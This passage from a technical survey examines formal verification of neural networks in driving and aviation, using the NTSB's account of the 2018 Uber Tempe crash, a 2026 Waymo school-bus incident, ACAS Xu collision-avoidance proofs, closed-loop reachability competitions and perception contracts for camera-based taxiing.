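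The method was evaluated on UCF101, a standard video dataset. NNV, which also took part in the 2026 competition, has since added support for video classifiers. Both handle classifiers that assign one label to a whole recorded clip. A driving system has to act while the video is still coming in, and it must locate each person and predict where they are heading.

Track matching assigns each new detection to an object the system is already following. A simple rule predicts where each object should be and chooses the assignment with the smallest total distance between predicted and detected positions. Suppose two pedestrians, Ann and Beth, cross in front of the car. The system predicts Ann at 105 pixels from the left edge and Beth at 106, then detects people at 104 and 108. Assigning the first detection to Ann and the second to Beth gives a total distance of 1 + 2 = 3, while the opposite assignment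 gives 5. If the system had predicted Beth at 104, the totals would be 5 and 3, and it would swap the two women's identities.

It is not obvious which property a verifier should prove about a tracker. Requiring that identities never swap is too strict when two pedestrians are walking the same way at the same speed, since a swap would barely affect the forecasts of their movement. If one is stepping into the road and the other is leaving it, a swap reverses both forecasts. A specification also has to state how long to keep a track while a van hides the person, and whether someone who reappears counts as the same person. Requiring the same tracks as on the unaltered video would avoid these decisions, but it would also certify any mistakes in those tracks.

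Errors also carry over from frame to frame. If the bounds leave two possible assignments in each frame, one second of video at 30 frames per second has about a billion possible histories. If the centre of a box is uncertain by one pixel in each frame, a speed estimated from two consecutive frames is uncertain by two pixels per frame, or 60 pixels per second. Measuring over a full second reduces this to 2 pixels per second, but only if the system has followed the same person throughout. The person may also have changed direction by then.

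## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software had tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds, but it repeatedly changed her label and each time discarded the record of where she had been.

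The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed these seconds from the car's data. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The left lane is the one next to the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
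|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the left lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
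| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | operator takes the wheel |

The car lost a little speed before the alert only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

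### Certified frames and changing labels

The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It reported no sensor fault, and nothing in the NTSB's findings points to tampering. The woman was crossing a lit road. The software could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", but it never labelled her a pedestrian.

Suppose a neural network chose the label, and every scan of the scene had a local robustness certificate of radius ε. Two successive scans could still have different labels if they were more than 2ε apart. (If they were closer, the point halfway between them would have both labels, which is impossible.) At 44 mph a car moves two metres in a tenth of a second, which shifts nearly every lidar reading, so successive scans would almost certainly be much more than 2ε apart. Every certificate could therefore have been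 valid while the label changed from "vehicle" to "other" and back.

The certificates would also have shown only that each label was constant, not that it was correct. The four labels fit poorly, since a person walking beside a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist.

### From a label to a predicted path

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its label. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. When an object's label changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it could not detect that the woman was moving across the road.

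The lost history is only part of the explanation. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had 1.1 seconds to build a track. The woman took about 2.4 seconds to cross the left lane, which is 4.1 metres wide, so she must have moved nearly two metres towards the car's lane while the label was steady. The software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, apparently because it gave more weight to the goal it had assumed than to the movement it had observed.

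Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it kept detecting the person and classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB's explanation of why the software never classified the victim as a pedestrian is not entirely consistent. In the factual section of its report, the NTSB attributes the failure to where she was crossing, but in the analysis it says that identifying objects is hard for any such system. If the factual section is right, the faulty assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks affected how the software classified her as well as how it predicted her path.

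People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross roads in the middle of a block. The company trained its operators for this, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered it. But the software's model of the world did not include it, and a proof about the classifier does not cover that model. A model-based guarantee could have had the same gap. If engineers had derived bₜ, the permitted behaviour of other road users, from the software's list of goals, a proof of "never collide" could have been valid and still not have covered this woman.

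Measuring the pedestrian's position seems to have been much less of a problem than classifying her or predicting her path. A perception contract, which states a bound on the error in the perceived state, would therefore have needed to cover her velocity as well as her position.

### The suppressed braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² (0.71 g), which could increase by no more than 5 m/s² per second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her. If the car still could not avoid the collision within the limits, the software then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake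 hard just to make an impact less severe. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the suppression because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

The speeds in the table give a rough estimate of how much each setting mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. According to police tests, it could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. With Uber's two limits but no suppression, the car would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph, because the deceleration would have taken about 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and immediate braking, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

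An earlier prediction would have made a much larger difference. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the point of collision, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the original limits.

The braking settings are part of the policy π in the formula for "never collide", so a function-based guarantee about the classifier could not have covered them. Changing them could have altered the outcome even if the labels had stayed the same.

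The car was a Volvo XC90 with factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active and no reaction from the driver. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo's pedestrian detection was specified for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at the time. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

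### The operator

Uber relied on the operator whenever the software could not avoid a collision. Her phone was at the bottom of the centre console, streaming a television show. She looked down towards that spot about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before impact. She touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Over the whole trip, she looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving.

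The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

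A certificate for a perception network does not guarantee that the operator is paying attention, and it might even make distraction more likely. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in an automated system when those failures are rare. A more reliable classifier could therefore have led to fewer emergencies but left the operator less ready for those that remained.

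### Would steadier labels have prevented the crash?

Robustness guarantees might well have prevented the crash. If the software had labelled the woman a pedestrian early on and kept that label, it would also have kept her tracking history and could have predicted from her velocity that she would cross. To stop within its braking limits, the car had to start braking no later than roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. Better perception might also have made the suppression of braking unnecessary, since Uber had introduced it to deal with false alarms.

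Uber's simulation is consistent with this. With software from September 2018, the car correctly labels the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicts that she will cross, starts braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoids her. But the new software also kept an object's past positions when its label changed, could give pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and no longer suppressed braking. The simulation doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the better label.

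A steady label helps only if it is correct or the rest of the software can handle a wrong one. The label "bicycle" stayed steady for 1.1 seconds but led to a wrong prediction, which might have lasted longer if the label had. A label that changes often does much less damage once the software keeps an object's past positions across label changes. Robust perception was relevant to this crash, but it would not have guaranteed the correct response.

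### How far one crash can be generalised

The logs record each step of the crash, so this one case is enough to show that a car can hit someone through a chain of faults that frame-by-frame certificates do not rule out. The crash is not a counterexample to a published guarantee, because nobody had certified Uber's perception system.

This crash cannot establish how common such chains are. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the timeline of one fatal trip doesn't show how often labels flickered harmlessly on the other trips. The crash is also weak evidence about the value of robustness elsewhere, since crashes that good perception prevents produce no accident reports. Claims about what would have saved the woman depend on models of the car and of her movements. Volvo and Uber ran the two simulations, and both had an interest in the results.

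### A Waymo car and a school bus

A more recent investigation concerns a Waymo car with no one inside. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car approached a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It did not hit anyone.

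As in Tempe, there is no report of an adversarial perturbation, and the failure involved the connection between perception, a decision rule and a human backup. But in Tempe the software failed to recognise the danger in time and the human did nothing, whereas in Austin the car's first response was correct and a human then gave it wrong information. The car's rule for using the human's answer was therefore as important as its cameras. In the formula for "never collide", that answer would be part of the observation oₜ, and a certificate covering small changes to camera images would not cover a false "No".

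The law also requires a driver to remain stopped while the signals are active, so a network could recognise the bus correctly in every frame and the car could still set off too early. As in Tempe, better perception might have helped, because a car that identified the stop arms with certainty might not have needed to query the assistant. The preliminary report does not explain why the car sent the query or why the assistant answered as they did.

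The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, had already opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a media report of an incident in Atlanta similar to the Austin case (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Waymo updated its software and issued a recall that December. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Austin's school district documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA has since opened a review of whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the installation was complete. The regulator describes the defect as the vehicle passing a bus after initially slowing or stopping, which is a fault in a sequence of actions. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received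 no citations since March 2026.

These repeated incidents are better evidence of a recurring fault than a single crash would be, but they don't show that a remote assistant was involved each time. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The safety specialist Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Details may change before then, as they did after Tempe. KJZZ (2018), an Arizona radio station, reported from the preliminary findings on that crash that the car had detected the woman six seconds before impact and determined that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds. The final figures were 5.6 and 1.2 seconds.

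## Aircraft collision avoidance: from network properties to flight paths

In Tempe, much of what went wrong happened after the car had located the woman. Aircraft collision avoidance lets researchers study this later stage alone, because the networks receive positions and speeds instead of sensor data. The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. It advises its own aircraft, the ownship, how to turn to avoid another, the intruder.

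The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best advisory for each situation beforehand and stored the results in a lookup table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced the verifier of that name, the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and there was concern that approved aircraft hardware could not hold it. Engineers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs:

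| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | the intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's | radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second |

The system selects a network based on two more quantities, the previous advisory (five options) and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second.

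### Properties with a physical meaning

Limits on these five inputs, unlike limits on pixels, describe a recognisable encounter. *Reluplex* defines ten properties, which have since become a standard test for verifiers. The third states that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict":

for every input with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960: the score of "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

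The fifth states that if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn:

for every input with 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400: the score of "strong right" is the lowest.

Reluplex proved the third property for all 42 networks it applies to, and the fifth for the one network it applies to. The second property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The eighth failed because a network did not match the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

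Reluplex took 5.4 hours on the fifth property alone and about ten days on all the queries it finished. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed six hours in total for 186 ACAS Xu instances, or just under two minutes each on average. These are time limits, not solving times, and the hardware is newer, but they show that the organisers now expect verifiers to be much faster than Reluplex was.

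### Searching backwards from a collision

*Reluplex* left open whether following the advisories would keep the aircraft apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) investigated this question for the same family of networks.

Bak and Tran chose assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and a new advisory arrives every second. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is inactive. It is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation left, which is a near mid-air collision. Bak and Tran call this a collision and check for it only once a second.

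A real system must also cope with sensor noise, slow reactions and an intruder that turns. A safety proof that leaves these out would therefore be only a minimum requirement, but a collision that occurs without them must have another cause.

The method rounds the state of the two aircraft before passing it to the network. In their first attempt, Bak and Tran rounded positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. All states in one cell receive the same advisory, so one run of the network is enough to find it.

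The search then works backwards from the unsafe states, which Bak and Tran divide into 1,267,200 pieces, each with a particular last advisory. For each piece, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following that advisory. This earlier region overlaps several grid cells. They run the network on each cell, keep only those for which it gives the required advisory, and repeat the process for the second before that.

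If no cells are left, the aircraft cannot reach that piece. If a cell lies beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. Because of the rounding, this path may not exist in the original system, so Bak and Tran replay it without rounding. If the replay does not end in a collision, they refine the grid and search again.

The method does not analyse the network's layers, so it works for any architecture. However, it needs a system with few inputs, because each added input multiplies the number of cells. A proof also covers only the system with rounding, so an engineer would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft for the proof to apply.

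### Four collisions

The first search usually found a collision in the original system, without rounding, in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four cases in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Length in one-second steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 59 | the ownship starts turning as soon as the intruder is in range, but is too slow |
| 114 | 1,100 | 62 | the ownship turns into the intruder's path |
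| 964 | 1,198 | 76 | the ownship keeps turning right for too long |
| 111 | 390 | 159 | the advisory switches from weak left to strong right |

In the second case, the intruder approaches from behind at about 750 mph, while the ownship flies at 78 mph. For seven steps the system advises "clear of conflict". It then orders a right turn, and by the end the ownship has turned by almost 90 degrees and is 254 feet from the intruder. The starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had never turned, so the system caused this collision.

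In the fourth case, a slower intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship. The input angle is near −π just to the right of this line and near π just to the left, so it jumps from one end of its range to the other as the intruder crosses, even though the situation hardly changes. The advisory switches at that moment, and Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause of the collision. A local robustness certificate for the angle −π would not help, because a small perturbation set around −π does not contain π.

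The third case barely qualifies, since the aircraft end 498.5 feet apart. It requires a difference in vertical speed. At the same altitude, the system with rounding was safe for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

Bak and Tran did prove that, with a finer grid, the system with rounding has no collisions if the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. But it covers only part of the speed range, because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 mph and the networks are supposed to work from 100 feet per second upwards.

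These collisions are rare. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at the same altitude, about 17 in 1.5 million ended in a collision. With changing altitude, about seven in 150 million did. None of these simulated collisions involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964. The simulations drew speeds and directions evenly from the permitted range, so these figures do not estimate the risk in real traffic.

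Engineers usually judge such systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without them. By that measure, a system that occasionally causes a collision can still be a great improvement, and an operator might reasonably accept it. But the result rules out a guarantee for the full range of speeds. It applies to an early prototype and may not hold for the lookup table or later versions.

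### Why correct advisories can lead to a collision

None of the ten properties applies at any point in the case where the ownship turns into the intruder's path, so this collision is possible even if all ten hold. Eight require nearly opposite headings or an ownship faster than the intruder. The other two, properties 7 and 8, apply only to aircraft with a large vertical separation, and these two aircraft fly at the same altitude.

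Some properties describe encounters in which it is already too late to turn. In the third property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. In the fifth property, the aircraft are no more than 400 feet apart, which is within the 500 feet that Bak and Tran count as a collision. Proofs of these properties are still useful for finding inconsistent advisories, but they can't show that the system acts early enough.

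More properties of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose a verifier proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" while an intruder is approaching. A network that alternated between weak left and weak right every second would satisfy this property at every step, but the turns would cancel out, so the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead and could hit the intruder. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advisories and on how far the aircraft move between them, and a property about one run of a network includes neither.

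### Following a set of states forward

Most tools for closed loops work forwards from the start. They compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given time, in four steps:

1. Choose a set of possible starting states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the controller's output for all states in the set, for example with bound propagation.
3. Use the equations of motion to bound where the system could be when the controller next acts.
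4. Check whether the new set touches an unsafe state. If it does not, return to the second step with the new set.

If none of the sets computed up to the last step contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. If one does, the system may still be safe, because the sets usually include states that it can never reach.

A small example shows how this excess grows. A cart starts at a position x between −1 and 1 and should move to 0. Every second, its controller moves it by −x/2, which halves its distance from 0. A tool that bounds the movement separately computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for it. The tool then adds this to the range of x and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for the cart's next position, because it does not account for the fact that a cart on the right always moves left. After ten steps, the computed range is about −58 to 58, although the cart is within 0.001 of its target.

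Better tools keep track of how the output depends on the state, for example by writing the movement as −x/2 plus or minus a small error. If that error is 0.01 per step, the computed range settles at about 0.02 on either side, because the controller halves earlier errors at each step. Errors still build up in a system that amplifies small differences.

Tools can also split the starting set into smaller pieces, but this multiplies the work. The work grows further if the set contains states with different advisories, because the tool has to follow each advisory separately, and each may branch again at the next step.

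### The 2026 closed-loop competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition in which researchers compare such tools. CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach took part in 2026. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, the winner of the competition for networks alone. The twelve benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools settled essentially the same instances. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for instance, cut its time on one double-pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

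The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. But the tools can prove statements about behaviour that no verifier has proved for a large image classifier. In one benchmark, a car with adaptive cruise control, whose controller has five layers of 20 neurons, follows a car that suddenly slows down. The tools had to prove that the distance between the cars stays above a safe minimum for five seconds, and all four did so in 3.2 seconds or less. This is a simple agent-level guarantee, for one manoeuvre and a narrow range of starting speeds.

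Other benchmarks show how quickly the errors accumulate. In one, a spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds. Simulations suggest that its controller is safe, but CORA's reachable set grows too large for a proof. JuliaReach proved safety only after the range of starting velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety condition.

In another benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds the specification covers. CORA completed the proof only for a starting set reduced to 40% of its size in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

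Training affects how easy a controller is to verify, as it does for image classifiers. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The result can also depend on how often the controller acts. Immrax models the controller as acting continuously, while the other three tools model it as acting at fixed intervals. For a single pendulum, the other three proved that the specification holds, but immrax found a violation under continuous control.

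### VerticalCAS

One of the twelve benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is closely related to ACAS Xu but advises a pilot to climb or descend rather than turn. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons and three inputs: the difference in altitude, the ownship's climb rate, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

At the start, the ownship is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it at one of four rates. Let d(k) be the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's after k seconds, in feet. The specification is

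for every permitted start, every permitted choice of acceleration by the pilot, and every k from 1 to 10: d(k) > 100 or d(k) < −100.

After an advisory to climb, for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The tools covered only two cases, one in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration and one in which the pilot always chooses the worst, which brings the ownship closest to the intruder. They did not cover other combinations of these choices.

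| Initial descent (ft/s) | Always the middle acceleration | Always the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight results, and JuliaReach obtained the same four results for the middle acceleration. Sasaki and colleagues list no results for immrax. Each result took less than half a second to compute. Even the proofs in the first row do not show that the system meets the specification as written, because a pilot who varies the acceleration could reach other states and receive other advisories.

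No advisory from the networks could have prevented the violations in the last two rows. Suppose the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upwards at g/3, the strongest option. The benchmark's equations put it 108.9 feet above the intruder after one second and 99.5 feet after two, which violates the specification. With an initial descent of 28.5 feet per second, the separation would be even smaller.

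The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and the specification ends 15 seconds before that point, so a violation is not a near mid-air collision. The specification tests whether the ownship keeps its distance in altitude early on, but not whether the aircraft are safely apart when they pass.

### State without perception

All of these controllers receive quantities such as distance, angle and speed directly. In the formula for "never collide", the observation oₜ would be the relevant part of the true state sₜ, and the formula would not need the camera function h. The cruise-control proof, for instance, assumes that the controller receives the exact distance to the car ahead.

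Both methods would be much harder to apply if the network took a camera image as input instead of these quantities. A forward tool would first have to bound every image the camera could record from any state in the set. Rounding would not make a backward search feasible, because even a small image has far too many possible combinations of pixel values to check.

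## An aircraft that taxis by camera

Boeing has developed an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the wing supplies images to TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network whose input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's offset (its distance from the centre line in metres) and its heading (the angle between its nose and the line). A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

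In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues require that the offset never exceed 8 metres and the heading never exceed 35 degrees. Both requirements concern the aircraft's true position, and its equations of motion are simple. But h, the camera function in the formula for "never collide", is missing. It would have to describe every image the camera can record from a given position, and the same spot on a taxiway looks different at noon, at dusk and in the rain. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to model this range of images mathematically.

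Certifying individual images does not fill the gap. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a search that found sequences of image disturbances causing a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft off the taxiway. Researchers have since tried to avoid modeling the real camera by training a network to imitate it, assuming a limit on the estimation error, monitoring the estimates, and measuring how often they are wrong.

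### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a smaller network that does the same job from grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. (This is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) A simulated Cessna taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, with the steering angle

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

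where p is the estimated offset and θ the estimated heading. If the aircraft is two metres off the line and points straight ahead, a correct estimate gives a steering angle of about 1.5 degrees back towards the line.

Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 flight simulator images, taken at offsets of up to 11 metres and headings of up to 30 degrees, to produce similar images. The generator receives the offset, the heading and two latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. They trained a smaller ReLU network to copy the generator because verifiers could not process the original.

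Joining this copy to the taxiing network produces a network with four inputs instead of 128, which is small enough for the closed-loop methods used on aircraft collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all positions in the cell and all permitted latent values. They used these bounds and the equations of motion to find the cells that the aircraft could reach next. A program then worked backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edge, as Bak and Tran did from collisions, and marked every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway.

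The unmarked cells are provably safe. They include every offset on the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side, when the heading is reasonably small. In the undecided cells, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, and it probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

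This is an agent-level guarantee for a system that steers by images, but it covers only images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues estimated how much that leaves out by finding the closest generated image to each training image. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But a close match does not extend the proof to the real image, since the taxiing network may respond differently to the two. The comparison also used the generator's own training images, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

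They had to narrow the set of images further because the generator produced faulty ones when a latent variable was near either end of its range of −1 to 1. They limited both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which by their measure hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images.

The 2026 verification competition includes a benchmark, LinearizeNN, that uses the same joined network. Ladner and colleagues list its inputs as two state variables and two latent variables, again limited to ±0.8. The benchmark's designers approximated the network with a set of linear formulas, each for its own region of inputs. The verifier has to prove that the network's output y stays within a stated margin of the formula:

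A·x + b + lower margin ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + upper margin.

A closed-loop verification tool can then combine the simpler formulas with the equations of motion, adding the margins as uncertainty. The benchmark therefore checks one step of a closed-loop proof.

### A limit on the error

A proof can also leave images out entirely and assume a limit on how wrong the estimates are. Suppose the aircraft is x metres from the centre line, and the network's estimate is x + e, where e is the error. At each step the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, so the new offset is

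x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e.

Assume that the error is never larger than 0.4 + 0.2|x|, so the estimates may get worse farther from the line. Then

|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5(0.4 + 0.2|x|) = 0.6|x| + 0.2.

An aircraft within 0.5 metres of the line will still be within 0.5 metres after every later step, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. An aircraft that starts 5 metres out will be within 3.2 metres after one step and within about 0.85 metres after five.

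This arithmetic is a complete proof if the limit on e holds, but nobody has proved that limit for every image the camera might record. A single image that exceeds it can break the guarantee. If the aircraft is 0.5 metres to the right and the network places it 2.5 metres to the left, the correction moves it further right, to 1.75 metres.

The assumed limit is a simple perception contract. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, define a contract as a set of pairs, each made up of a true state and an estimate. For every pair in the set, acting on the estimate must keep the system within its invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. In the example, the invariant is the strip within 0.5 metres of the line. An estimate z keeps the aircraft inside it exactly when

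2x − 1 ≤ z ≤ 2x + 1.

When the aircraft is on the centre line, the contract allows the network's estimate to be off by up to a metre in either direction. If the aircraft is 0.5 metres to the right, the network may overestimate the offset by up to 1.5 metres but underestimate it by only 0.5. A contract based on what the controller needs can therefore allow larger errors than a symmetrical limit would.

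An earlier paper, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), uses data to fit linear formulas that predict the network's typical estimate from the true state. It then finds the largest region around each prediction that keeps the system safe. Hsieh and colleagues measured how often the network's real estimates fell inside these regions. In some conditions more than 90% did, but in parts of the state space the match was poor.

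Astorga and colleagues learn contracts with more flexible shapes. One of their test systems is a simulated electric car that uses LaneNet, a lane-detection network. They collected 24,144 pairs of true and estimated positions on three types of road, by day and at dawn, and divided them into 40 regions by heading and distance from the lane's centre. Every estimate led to a safe action in 30 regions, but some estimates in the other ten did not. They acknowledge that the car is not safe with its current network. When the car is at the edge of the road and pointing outwards, the network often fails and the controller steers the car off the road.

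For speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, their program found a contract for all 40 regions, although in the ten unsafe regions the contract covers only the safe estimates. They also ran 800 more simulated drives to test contracts of this kind. The contracts correctly classified the new estimates as safe or unsafe 99.89% of the time in safe regions, but only 88.57% of the time in unsafe ones.

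Even the provable half of the argument has a gap. The program that checks a contract sometimes returned false counterexamples because of rounding and approximated trigonometry. Astorga and colleagues accepted a contract if the program found no real counterexamples, but they conceded that they had not strictly proved it safe.

Later work, such as *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), has extended contracts to aircraft landing but has not removed the need for testing. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still relies on data to check that a network meets its contract. It proposes that the controller infer a set of possible true states from each observation and plan for the most dangerous one. In the taxiing example, an estimate of 1 metre is compatible with any true offset from 0.5 to 1.75 metres, so the controller would plan for the most dangerous offset in that range.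 If the real error exceeds the assumed limit, the set may not contain the true offset.

### Learning the limit from samples

Dean, Matni, Recht and Ye showed in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2020) that a finite number of images can be enough to limit a network's error at all positions, including those between the samples. Their result applies to systems with known linear equations of motion. It requires that the states are sampled densely enough, that the image changes smoothly with the state, and that the network's estimate changes smoothly with the image.

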